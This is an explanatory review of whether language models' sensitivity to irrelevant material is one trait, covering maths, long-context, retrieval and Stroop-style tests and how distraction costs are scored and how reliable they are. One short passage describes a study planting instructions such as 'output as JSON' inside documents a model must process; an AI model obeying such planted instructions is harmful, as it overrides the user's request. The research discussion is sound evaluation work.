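# Whether language model distractibility is a single trait across tasks

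## The question and the four kinds of test

Distractibility is a language model's tendency to answer less accurately when its input contains distractors, meaning material that gives no evidence about the correct answer. A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots, document-search tools and coding assistants run on such programs. Developers mostly test them on clean questions, but in use, questions come with distractors such as an unnecessary detail from a customer or a passage that a search engine returned by mistake. The distraction cost is the performance a model loses when someone adds a distractor without changing the question or the correct answer.

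Few researchers dispute that distractions can lower a language model's performance. It is much less clear whether these losses come from one underlying weakness, which models have to different degrees, or from several largely unrelated weaknesses. No published study appears to have tested one set of models on all the main kinds of distraction test and analysed the losses together, so the evidence on either side is indirect.

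The answer matters to anyone who tests a model with one kind of distractor and deploys it among others. The stakes are easy to see in medicine. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each added sentence used a medical term from one of the wrong options in a way irrelevant to the case. In one question, the candidate must identify the type of virus causing a six-year-old boy's painful urination. The added sentence reports the patient's joke that his favourite mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, treated the joke as a hint and wrongly chose a single-stranded DNA virus. Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence.

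A hospital might use this benchmark, whose distractors are jokes in case notes, to choose between two models, and then connect the chosen model to a search engine over medical textbooks. The distractors would then be passages from the wrong chapter. If distractibility is one trait, the chosen model should still be the safer of the two. If it is several, the hospital has learnt only which model is less distracted by jokes.

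### Context, correlation and latent traits

A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces an answer: the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents the software has attached, and whatever the model has already written. Engineers measure its length in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and 128,000 tokens is roughly the length of a long novel. The model can draw only on this text and on what training has fixed in its parameters. Relevant and irrelevant text reach it as the same kind of input, with no label to tell them apart.

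A correlation across models compares two scores for each model in a set. For example, twenty models might each be scored on how much accuracy they lose to irrelevant clauses in maths problems and how much they lose to long filler. The two losses are positively correlated if the models that lose most to one also tend to lose most to the other. The coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and r² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other would account for.

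In the medical study, Vishwanath and colleagues tested the same models with distractor sentences and with excerpts from a standard textbook, *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*. The excerpts changed accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%. Models that lost more accuracy with the excerpts tended to lose more with the distractor sentences too, with r² of 0.17 for terms used in a non-medical sense and 0.18 for remarks about somebody else's health. The loss on one test therefore accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the loss on the other. That figure should be read with caution because the excerpts were meant to help, so the textbook loss mixes help with harm. Both losses are also measured from the same clean score, so a lucky run on the clean questions would inflate both.

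Inferring a trait from a correlation is a further step. If a school finds that its fast runners also tend to jump far, a coach might infer an unobserved property, "leg power", that would explain why the two results go together. Statisticians call such an inferred property a latent trait. More events make the inference stronger, because one hidden quantity then has to explain the correlation between every pair.

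It can also mislead when a third factor affects both measures. If the pupils are aged from six to sixteen, the older ones run faster and jump farther, but the link may be very small within a single year group. For language models, the equivalent of age is general capability, which is closely tied to size and tends to make models that are good at one benchmark good at others. Vishwanath and colleagues found that accuracy on the clean questions accounted for 58% of the variation in robustness to one type of sentence and 49% for the other, roughly three times what the textbook loss accounted for. Weak models may lose on everything, which would make two losses correlate even without any special weakness for distractors.

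### Irrelevant clauses in maths problems

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context (GSM-IC), a test built from school arithmetic that later work often returns to. In one item, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the solver has to give Jessica's present age, which is 24. The altered version adds, just before the question, that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. The original sentences and the answer stay the same.

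The researchers generated 58,052 variants of 100 base problems, using templates that varied the topic of the added sentence, the overlap between its names and those in the problem, and the size of its number. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which a worked example with its steps written out precedes the problem, an OpenAI model of the time called code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the unaltered problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 variants. For only 6 of the 100 base problems did it solve every sampled variant. In a problem about a year's supply of soap, the correct answer was $48. When the added sentence mentioned a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model, under one prompting method, used the ten months in its calculation and answered $960.

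Shi and colleagues chose the 100 problems because at least one of their prompting methods already solved them, so the 95% was bound to be high. Any change to the wording might have caused some of the drop. But this selection cannot explain why some distractors lowered accuracy more than others. The model solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on the problem's topic.

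*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of irrelevant material in a problem, rather than always adding one sentence. Its benchmark, GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context), generates each problem from a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose links are arithmetic relations. A program first fixes the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then attaches others that the answer doesn't depend on. In one two-step problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The light version adds one statement about shops on another campus. The hard version adds more than a dozen statements, several of which build on the relevant quantities and so look like further steps.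 The steps needed to reach the answer, 4, are the same in every version.

Yang and colleagues tested six models with between 1 and 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each setting. On problems with five reasoning steps, xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. These figures are low partly because a solution counted as correct only if every equation in it was correct. Accuracy on the final answer alone fell less. Adding distractors also lowered scores more on problems with more steps, which makes it harder to summarize a model's distractibility in a single number.

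### Long-context filler

Other tests hide one useful passage in a great deal of text, a design called needle in a haystack. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) trace part of the concern to *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper in which Liu and colleagues varied the position of information in a long context and found that models favour the start and end and neglect the middle. Gao and colleagues varied the surrounding text instead, and shuffled the passages so that the effects of position would average out.

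Each of their items consists of a question, a passage that contains the answer, and filler that brings the context to a set length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The mildest filler is one repeated string: "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow." Other runs used arbitrary Wikipedia passages or hard negatives, passages that look relevant to the question but do not support the answer. The question and the passage containing the answer never changed. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the four models scored as follows, in percent correct at 4,000 and then at 128,000 tokens.

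| Model | Repeated filler | Random Wikipedia passages | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.0 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 30.5 | 57.5 → 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 → 87.0 | 88.5 → 82.5 | 82.5 → 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 → 68.0 | 78.5 → 44.5 | 74.0 → 32.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 → 91.5 | 94.0 → 91.5 | 88.0 → 77.5 |

Each cell is based on 200 questions. The researchers have two measurements of the hard-negative condition, and these differ by at most 2.5 points in any cell of the table, which gives some idea of the noise.

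Length alone barely lowers the scores of two of these models. Qwen2.5-7B loses 16.5 points, although Llama-3.1-8B, which is nearly the same size, loses 2. When hard negatives replace the filler, Llama loses 20.5 points over the same range of lengths, so its resistance to added length does not extend to look-alikes. The order of the models still hardly changes from column to column. The 80-billion-parameter model always loses least, Llama-3.1-8B comes next, and only the two worst change places. This is weak evidence for a single trait, because four models are far too few for a correlation and the steadiest is ten times the size of the next largest.

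The title of the study refers to a further experiment, in which Gao and colleagues held the length at 128,000 tokens and changed only the share of hard negatives in the filler. With none, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0%. With a tenth it scored 72.5%, and with nothing but hard negatives 62.0%, so the first tenth did more than half of the damage. They explain the shape of the curve by the way a model distributes attention, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. The weights add up to one, so whatever one passage gains the others lose. If p is the share of hard negatives, the attention left for the passage with the answer is

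α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a is the competition that the milder filler would offer if it made up all the distracting text, b is the same for hard negatives, and c stands for the question and instructions. When b is much larger than a, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens.

For Llama-3.1-8B the researchers estimated b at about 340 times a, using the small set of attention heads (the components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones) that contribute most to retrieval. At that ratio, if a tenth of the distractors are hard negatives, they account for about 97% of the competition from distractors. The account fits the accuracy curves well. But when Gao and colleagues artificially sharpened the attention weights, which by this account should have favoured the passage with the answer, accuracy fell. They attribute this to the model having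 learnt to work with unsharpened weights. This is plausible, but no successful intervention yet supports the causal part of the account.

### Off-topic retrieved passages

Many products look up passages related to the user's question and place them in the model's context, rather than relying on what the model learnt in training. This is known as retrieval-augmented generation, and some of the passages inevitably fail to answer the question. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born. A passage giving the 1843 birth date of his son Robert is a hard negative because it is related to the question but doesn't answer it, whereas a passage about tidal power would be plainly off-topic.

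*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of off-topic documents separately from that of look-alike documents, or hard negatives. It used 270 questions that human annotators had written about 85 long documents. A model received each question with its source document alone, with two or four hard negatives added, or with two or four random documents added. The random documents were the hard negatives of other questions, so the two sets had the same origin and similar lengths, between 10 and 40 pages per document. The question, the source document and the rule for placing it among the others stayed the same.

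OpenAI's gpt-5-mini answered 76.3% of the questions correctly from the source document alone. With two random documents added it answered 76.7%, a difference of one question, and with four it answered 74.8%. With two and four hard negatives, it answered 73.7% and 70.7%. Random documents lowered the accuracy of Google's gemini-3.5-flash and xAI's grok-4.3 by 1.1 to 3.7 points, and with four documents added, Gemini did slightly worse among random ones than among hard negatives. The gap between the two kinds of document was statistically significant only for gpt-5-mini, with both amounts of text pooled (p = 0.016). Truly off-topic documents therefore seem to reduce accuracy only slightly for models of this generation.

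That seems at odds with the 34 points Qwen2.5-7B lost as random Wikipedia passages lengthened its context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, though the models and the amount of text differ. The comparison also shows that the usual categories of these tests overlap, because a long context full of random Wikipedia passages is both a filler test and an off-topic passage test.

Amiraz and colleagues gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and instructed them to answer from the passage, or decline if it did not contain the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as one minus the probability that the model declines. These scores correlated strongly across seven models of between 3 and 70 billion parameters, so a passage that misled one model tended to mislead the others. Passages with higher scores also did more harm when placed next to the right passage. Better search engines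 returned more distracting passages, since an irrelevant passage has to resemble the question for them to retrieve it. These findings concern differences between passages, whereas a trait would require consistent differences between models. The models could agree perfectly on which passages are most misleading even if none were consistently more distractible than the others across different kinds of distractor.

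### Conflict with a word's usual meaning

In the task that the psychologist John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They take longer, and make somewhat more mistakes, when the word names a different colour. This effect of a conflict between what a word means and what the task requires is called Stroop interference. For language models, the term usually refers to extra errors rather than slower responses. Because text-only models can't see ink, Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, moved the conflict into a definition. One prompt gives a glossary in which "doctor" means "forest" and asks the model for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The right answer is "forest", but the ordinary meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weak associations, such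 as "class", in both the definition and the question, and keeps the same two candidate answers.

Wang does not count errors. For each prompt he or she computes the log-probability of the target minus that of the distractor,

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital),

and defines interference as the average S over several control words minus the S of the conflict prompt. For the doctor item, Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had an average S of about 16.6 in the control prompts and 8.0 in the conflict prompt, which makes the interference about 8.6. With an S of 8.0 the model still gave "forest" some 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". A model can therefore show heavy interference on this measure and never give a wrong answer, whereas the maths and document tests register nothing until an answer goes wrong.

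All 11 models showed positive interference on average, from 1.31 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 for Qwen2.5-7B. Five of these are base models that also appear in a version trained further to follow instructions, so the number of independent results is closer to six. The models also cover a narrow range of sizes, from one to nine billion parameters.

Wang's more informative result is that redefining a word produced more interference when the model had a stronger preference for the usual answer. Wang measured this preference with a separate prompt that had no glossary, testing, for example, how strongly each model preferred "hospital" to "forest" as a word related to "doctor". For each extra unit of preference on the log scale, interference rose by between 0.15 and 0.20 in three of the four kinds of redefinition: arbitrary ones like the doctor item, words with a second established meaning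 (such as "jaguar" for the car), and technical terms. In the fourth kind, where a word took on the meaning of its opposite, the slope was 0.026 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This exception matters because opposites are the closest parallel to the original colour task. The wording may explain it, since the prompts for opposites required a synonym while the others required a related word, but the result is still a reason to hesitate before treating "Stroop interference in text" as a single thing.

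### How the tests differ on their face

The tests differ most obviously in the amount of text. GSM-IC adds a sentence and GSM-DC at most fifteen statements. With two extra documents, a typical MUDDLE item runs to about 85 pages, and Gao and colleagues went up to 128,000 tokens. Wang's test adds no text, since the conflict prompt and its control differ in a single repeated word. If long-context losses come from thousands of tokens competing for attention, that is no reason to expect one familiar noun to cause trouble.

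Distractors also differ in how similar they are to the target, both within and between tests. On-topic clauses did more harm than off-topic ones in GSM-IC, and look-alike passages did more harm than repeated filler. In *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) found two distinct patterns in much smaller and older models, including BERT and GPT-2. In their items, the model reads that Sebastian lives in France and completes a sentence about the capital of his country. When the text also mentioned that somebody else lived in Indonesia, the probability of "Paris" fell sharply at the first such mention and comparatively little after that. Each unrelated addition, such as a remark that another person drives a car, lowered it a little more. The sharp first fall looks very much like what Gao and colleagues measured five years later with hard negatives in novel-length contexts. If there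 are two weaknesses rather than one, they may correspond to similar and dissimilar distractors rather than to maths problems and document search.

Unlike the other tests, the Stroop-style test involves conflict with a habitual response. An off-topic report on tidal power, for instance, doesn't conflict with any habit. In Wang's doctor prompt, the word "hospital" comes from associations the model acquired in training. It doesn't appear in the prompt, so trimming or filtering the context can't remove it. In the maths problems and the document tests, the misleading material is in the context, so deleting it removes the distraction.

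Still, the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that in most benchmarks, as in school exams, all the information in a problem is relevant to its solution. A model trained on thousands of such problems may well have learned to use every number it finds, in which case the remark about Claire's father misleads it in much the same way as "doctor" does. The differences in appearance between the four tests are a fairly weak reason to doubt that they measure one thing, since tasks that look different can draw on the same ability, as sprinting and long jumping do.

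## What counts as distraction, and how to score it

Testing whether a model that loses accuracy to jokes in case notes also loses it to stray passages requires a definition of distraction that covers both losses and a score that makes them comparable. The usual term, "irrelevant", is too loose. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) considers four sentences that could be placed before the unfinished sentence "Greece is located on the continent of": "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia" and "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a linguists' stock example of grammatical nonsense. All four are irrelevant in the usual sense, because none supplies the information needed to complete the sentence correctly. But "Greece is in Asia" is a false claim about Greece's continent, while the sentence about Messi is unrelated to it, and there is no reason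 to expect the same effect from both.

### The definition

A distractor has to leave the question and the correct answer unchanged and give no evidence about that answer. Whether something is evidence depends on what the reader already knows. Imagine someone who understands the question and has read the rest of the prompt, but has no other knowledge of the answer. The extra material d carries no evidence if it gives this person no reason to change the probability of any candidate answer a:

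P(a | question, d) = P(a | question) for every a

The person must not already know the answer. Someone certain that Berlin is the capital of Germany would ignore "The capital of Germany is Munich", and the sentence would then be wrongly classified as carrying no evidence.

Material can count as a distractor whether or not it lowers a model's accuracy. The distraction cost is zero if accuracy stays the same and negative if it rises. If only harmful material counted, distractors would harm models by definition, and there would be no point in asking which models they harm most.

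In practice, the condition holds only approximately. The passage about Robert Lincoln's birth in 1843 implies that his father, Abraham, was born well before then, which is some evidence about Abraham's birth date. But it doesn't settle the question or favour any particular wrong date, so it is still reasonable to count the passage as a distractor.

Researchers filter distractors so that they don't change the question or give away its answer. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, write the altered question as Q′ = Q + ΔQ, keep the correct answer and the wrong options fixed, and discard the item if a classifier detects a shift in the question's meaning. They also cap the length of Q′ relative to Q, because long prompts lower accuracy by themselves. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, draw their longer distractors from Wikipedia. They reject any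 paragraph that contains the answer, the subject of the question, another valid answer to the same type of question, or a word close in meaning to the answer. These filters catch obvious leaks but would miss a paragraph that implied the answer in other words.

### Hard cases

Kukreja and colleagues also provide useful test cases by placing different texts before "The capital of Germany is" and recording how the model's score for "Berlin" changes. The score is a logit, the number a model computes for each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth, and a rise of 1.8 multiplies them by about six. The last column applies the definition above.

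| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in logit of "Berlin" | Distractor? |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | No, it states the answer |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | No, it is evidence for a wrong answer |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | Not in this prompt, because it clarifies the question |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | Yes |
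| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | Yes |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 | Yes |

The sentence about France is the hardest to classify. It doesn't identify Germany's capital, so it looks like a distractor that happens to help. But "The capital of Germany is" could continue with "a popular destination" as well as with a name, and the France sentence shows that a name is wanted. Niu and colleagues give a clearer example. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top candidates included "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top candidates became "Spanish", "Spain" and the first part of "Castilian". In both examples, the added sentence changes the question. If the prompt had explicitly asked for the name of Germany's capital city, the France sentence would be an ordinary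 hard negative, like the Robert Lincoln passage.

The false statement about Munich is harmful, but it shouldn't count as distraction. A reader who didn't know the answer would be right to reply "Munich". The prompt conflicts with what the model learnt in training, and developers of document-search products often want the model to follow the prompt. A low score here may therefore show that the model relied on the supplied text, not that it was distracted. Niu and colleagues used false statements about something other than the subject of the question. Their prompts state that bananas are green on the inside and then ask about mangoes, or say that Japan is in Africa and then ask about Greece. These do count as distraction, since the colour of a banana is no evidence about a mango. They also raised the score of the misleading word more than true statements did.

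Added text that raises accuracy without clarifying anything still counts as a distractor. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, Kukreja and colleagues kept the abstract that supports the answer and appended irrelevant ones. The accuracy of Pythia-6.9B rose from 62% to 66% with one irrelevant abstract, and was 60% with four. The gain may well be chance. It should still be scored as an accuracy loss of −4 points, because a researcher who discards such gains but keeps the losses will find a positive average loss even where the distractors do nothing.

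Embedded instructions are a different problem, because an instruction such as "output as JSON" isn't evidence for or against an answer. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) plant three such instructions in a document that the model has to translate or otherwise process. If the prompt makes clear that only the user's instruction counts, the planted instructions don't change the correct output, so they are distractors. The published score is the pass rate on documents that contain them. Measuring how much they lower the pass rate would also require testing the documents without them.

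CogLoadBench, the benchmark in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026), varies five features of a prompt, but only the number of distractors and their similarity to the target fit the definition given above. The other three are the order of the steps in a problem, a second task that the model must do alongside the first, which changes what the prompt asks, and a detail that the model has to infer because the prompt no longer states it. In the paper, shuffling the steps within maths problems lowered the average accuracy of five models from 89.5% to 76.3%, but distraction didn't cause this loss, because a shuffled problem contains only what the solver needs. If all five features counted, "distractibility" would mean sensitivity to how a prompt is written.

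The remaining case is the Stroop word, which is part of the stimulus and can't be deleted. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task to text by giving 54 models a colour word and a colour label and asking for the label. The label is in the prompt, so the word adds no evidence about it. Stroop interference counts as distraction if "adding a distractor" includes replacing a neutral word with a conflicting one, as Wang did in replacing "class" with "doctor".

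The choice of baseline affects the distraction score. Hou and colleagues compared conflicting trials with matching ones, such as the word RED labelled red. On average, the models were right on 92.6% of the matching trials and 55.5% of the conflicting ones. But a model that ignores the instruction and reports the word gets every matching trial right, so the 37.1-point gap combines the harm from conflict with any help from the match. Trials with a word that names no colour would separate the two. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of conflicting trials, which accounts for most of their 44.5% error rate. Counting these errors requires no baseline, but it misses errors that a distractor causes without supplying the wrong answer.

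Prompt length also complicates the choice of baseline. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two controls. One prompt contains only the relevant text, and the other adds neutral filler, such as sentences from old literature, to match the length of the distracting version. The filler is a distractor under the definition, so comparison with the short prompt measures the whole effect of distraction, while comparison with the padded prompt measures the part that depends on what the distractors are about.

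### Three scores for one loss

Write p₀ for a model's accuracy on the clean prompts and p₁ for its accuracy when they contain distractors. Then there are three common ways to express the loss:

absolute drop = p₀ − p₁

relative drop = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀

odds ratio = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1. Two models with different clean scores can have the same ten-point loss.

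| Model | Clean | With distractor | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 11% | 2.25 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 20% | 1.5 |

Distraction lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 80% and model B's from 50% to 40%. By the absolute score, the two are equally distractible, because each lost 10 percentage points. By the relative score, B is more distractible, because it lost a fifth of its accuracy while A lost a ninth. By the odds ratio, A is more distractible, because its odds of making an error rose 2.25-fold while B's rose 1.5-fold.

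The same reversal occurs in real data. When Gao and colleagues lengthened contexts full of hard negatives, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than Llama-3.2-1B in points (41.5 against 34.5) and by odds ratio (5.9 against 4.5), but Llama lost more in relative terms (60% against 56%).

Epidemiologists face this problem when they ask whether a treatment works better in one group than in another. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, if the treatment and the group both affect the outcome, the effect must differ between the groups on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Likewise, if two models have different clean scores and distraction lowers both, their losses can't be equal both in points and as a percentage. Calling two models "equally distractible" therefore involves choosing a scale, even if the choice is unstated.

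The best scale depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect needs the absolute drop. The relative drop, known as the performance drop rate, is common in robustness research, but Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out two faults. It treats gains and losses unequally, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 scores 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 scores −700%. It is also undefined for a question that a model got wrong at first and sometimes right after the change, so researchers who average over questions often leave such questions out.

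Ackerman and colleagues instead propose Cohen's h, the difference between the two accuracies after each accuracy p is transformed to 2·arcsin(√p). It is defined for every pair of accuracies, and a gain counts as much as the opposite loss. For the two models above, h is 0.28 for A and 0.20 for B, which ranks them in the same order as the odds ratio.

The odds ratio has a theoretical advantage for studying distractibility as a latent trait. Statisticians who analyse exams often assume that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If a distractor made every question harder by a fixed amount for every model, all models would have the same odds ratio on a given question, whatever their ability. Differences in the odds ratio would then indicate differences in distractibility rather than in general capability. Nobody has shown that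 this assumption holds for language models, so it only justifies reporting the odds ratio alongside the other scores. *Distributional interaction* warns against reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities when the outcome is common. Model A's odds ratio is 2.25, but its accuracy without the distractor (90%) is only 1.125 times its accuracy with it (80%).

The choice of score doesn't always change the conclusion. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports similar trends for all the robustness scores it compares, including relative drop. The choice is riskiest when the models differ widely in clean accuracy, as they would in the kind of panel a researcher would want for a study of correlations.

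### Floors and ceilings

If a model answers 99% of clean questions correctly, the test may be too easy to show the effect of a distractor that would lower the model's score on a harder test. Suppose a distractor has an odds ratio of 2.25 for every model. It lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.8%, from 90% to 80%, from 50% to 30.8% and from 10% to 4.7%. The loss ranges from 1.2 to 19.2 points, although the odds ratio is the same each time. The small loss at the top is called a ceiling effect, and the one at the bottom a floor effect. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, because a model can score that by guessing.

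In GSM-DC, going from one distractor to fifteen on problems with five reasoning steps lowered the accuracy of both Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1 by 24 points. GPT-4.1 fell to 2%, so it might have lost more on an easier set of problems. The odds ratios are 3.2 for Grok and about 17 for GPT-4.1, but the second is very unstable because GPT-4.1's final score is based on only two correct answers.

These effects can bias a study of correlations in either direction. If a test is so easy that every model scores near 100%, the losses are all close to zero and can't correlate with anything. If a set of models runs from very weak to very strong, the weakest and strongest may lose little on two tests because they have no room to lose more, while the models in between lose a lot on both. The losses would then correlate even if the two weaknesses had nothing in common. Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing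 questions on which every model scores well away from both ends of the scale, but this is hard when the models differ widely in ability.

### Averages, worst cases and losses that accuracy misses

An average can hide changes that cancel out. Ackerman and colleagues added a random passage to yes-or-no reading questions and found that the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama3-Instruct fell from 89% to 88%. On a version of Cohen's h that runs from −1 to 1, the average change was −0.01, but the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 0.05. The passage turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. Researchers can choose whether to count those flips as distractibility. The signed average estimates the change in performance a user can expect, and the unsigned average measures how far an irrelevant passage can move the answer.

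At the other extreme, a researcher can search for the most damaging distractor. Huang and colleagues had one model write additions to a question to steer another model towards a particular wrong option. They kept extending the most promising additions, and counted an attempt as successful when every answer they sampled from the target model was wrong. The average loss was about 45%. They had also screened out questions that looked hard to disturb, so this figure describes the worst that a search can find and isn't comparable with the loss from a randomly chosen sentence. When Kukreja and colleagues replaced the most damaging sentence for each question with a random, moderately damaging or fixed one, the size of the damage changed, but the same parts of the model showed the same pattern.

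Accuracy also misses the extra reasoning a model may need to answer correctly despite a distractor, much as it misses how slowly a person gives a correct answer in the Stroop task. *Lost in the Noise (2026)* reports that as distractors become more similar to the question, models write more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output, so the extra reasoning seems to come from treating similar material as useful rather than from having more text to read.

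Measuring inside the model is more sensitive, but the choice of quantity matters there too. In tests by Kukreja and colleagues, short unrelated statements lowered Llama-3.1-8B's logit for the correct answer by 1.45 on average. The correct answer's lead over its strongest rival shrank by only 0.28, because the rival's logit fell nearly as much, so the drop put the answer at little risk. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of text raised the correct answer's logit by 0.52 and its lead by 0.33. The −2.3 in the table of contexts is therefore a result for one query and does not apply to unrelated sentences in general.

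### How noisy is a difference?

Every score so far compares two noisy measurements, so it is noisier than either one. Noise weakens correlations, and the case for a single trait depends on correlations between scores on different tasks.

The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Suppose a researcher scores many models on clean prompts and on prompts with distractors. In both conditions the scores have variance σ² across models and reliability r. A share r of the variance then comes from lasting differences between the models, and the remaining (1 − r)σ² is noise, such as luck in which questions the test happened to include. The scores in the two conditions correlate at c. The variance of the difference between them, the absolute drop, is

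σ² + σ² − 2cσ² = 2σ²(1 − c)

If the noise in one condition is independent of the noise in the other, subtraction doesn't cancel it. The noise variances add up to 2σ²(1 − r). What remains comes from lasting differences between models in how much they lose:

2σ²(1 − c) − 2σ²(1 − r) = 2σ²(r − c)

Dividing this by the total variance gives the reliability of the difference:

(r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the result is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the difference between scores on two tests that are each 90% reliable is half noise. Models good at the clean questions are also good at the distracted ones. Subtraction removes this shared ability, which is most of the signal, but leaves all the noise.

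Unreliable distraction scores weaken the observed correlation between two kinds of distraction. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two scores reflect exactly the same trait and each has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities could easily mistake that for evidence of two partly separate weaknesses. Dividing the observed correlation by the same square root corrects for the noise on average, but the lower the reliabilities, the more the division magnifies any error in the observed correlation.

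Psychologists who study people know this well. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, average response times in each Stroop condition had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but the differences between conditions had reliabilities of 0.02 to 0.25. The formula above gives roughly this drop when the conditions correlate at about 0.9.

*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* notes that difference scores can be acceptable if the component scores are reliable and people truly differ in how much they change. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the reliability of the difference is 0.8. Distractors that sharply lower some models' scores and leave others unchanged therefore produce more reliable difference scores than distractors that take a few points off every model.

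The score with distractors keeps its reliability of 0.9 when used by itself, without the subtraction, but a high score may only mean that a model is good at the questions. *CogBattery* makes a similar trade-off when it analyzes the structure behind its scores. It averages accuracy over matching and conflicting Stroop trials instead of taking the difference, partly because such differences tend to be unreliable. The averages are more reliable, but a dimension found in them may be general capability and have little to do with distraction.

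Language models don't tire, get bored or improve with practice between sessions, so researchers can give them many more items than they can give people. By a standard formula, a test with k times as many comparable items has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the original reliability. A distraction score with a reliability of 0.5 therefore reaches 0.8 with four times as many items and 0.91 with ten times as many.

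The items have to be new. Asking a model the same questions again mostly returns the same answers if the model is set to always choose the most probable token. Variants of one question help less than the same number of unrelated questions. The problems of GSM-IC all derive from the same 100, so running more variants doesn't remove the luck in which 100 were chosen. More items also can't make up for having too few models. With 11 models, as in Wang's study, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.85, even if every distraction score is free of noise.

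Using the same questions in both conditions also reduces noise in the measured drop. A question that is too hard for a model on the clean prompt is usually too hard on the distracted one, so its effect cancels when the scores are subtracted. Suppose a model scores 90% on 200 questions and 80% on the same questions when a distractor is added, with 12% of its answers changing from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The standard error of the ten-point drop is about 2.5 points, against 3.5 with two separate sets of 200. The calculation above assumed independent noise, so it is pessimistic for well-paired tests.

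### The shared clean baseline

Noise can create a correlation, though it usually weakens one. Many studies subtract every distracted score from the same clean score, so luck on the clean questions shifts all of a model's measured drops in the same direction. This makes the drops correlate even without a shared trait.

In the earlier example, the reliability is 0.9 and the clean scores correlate at 0.8 with each set of distracted scores. If the noise in the three sets is independent, the expected correlation between two costs is as follows.

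| | Separate clean questions for each cost | One shared clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated weaknesses | 0 | 0.25 |
| One and the same weakness | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A shared baseline adds 0.25 in both rows. If the models did not really differ in how much their performance drops, and all the variation in the drops were noise, the correlation would still be 0.5. A perfect single trait with separate baselines gives the same correlation, so a researcher can't tell from the correlation alone which situation produced it.

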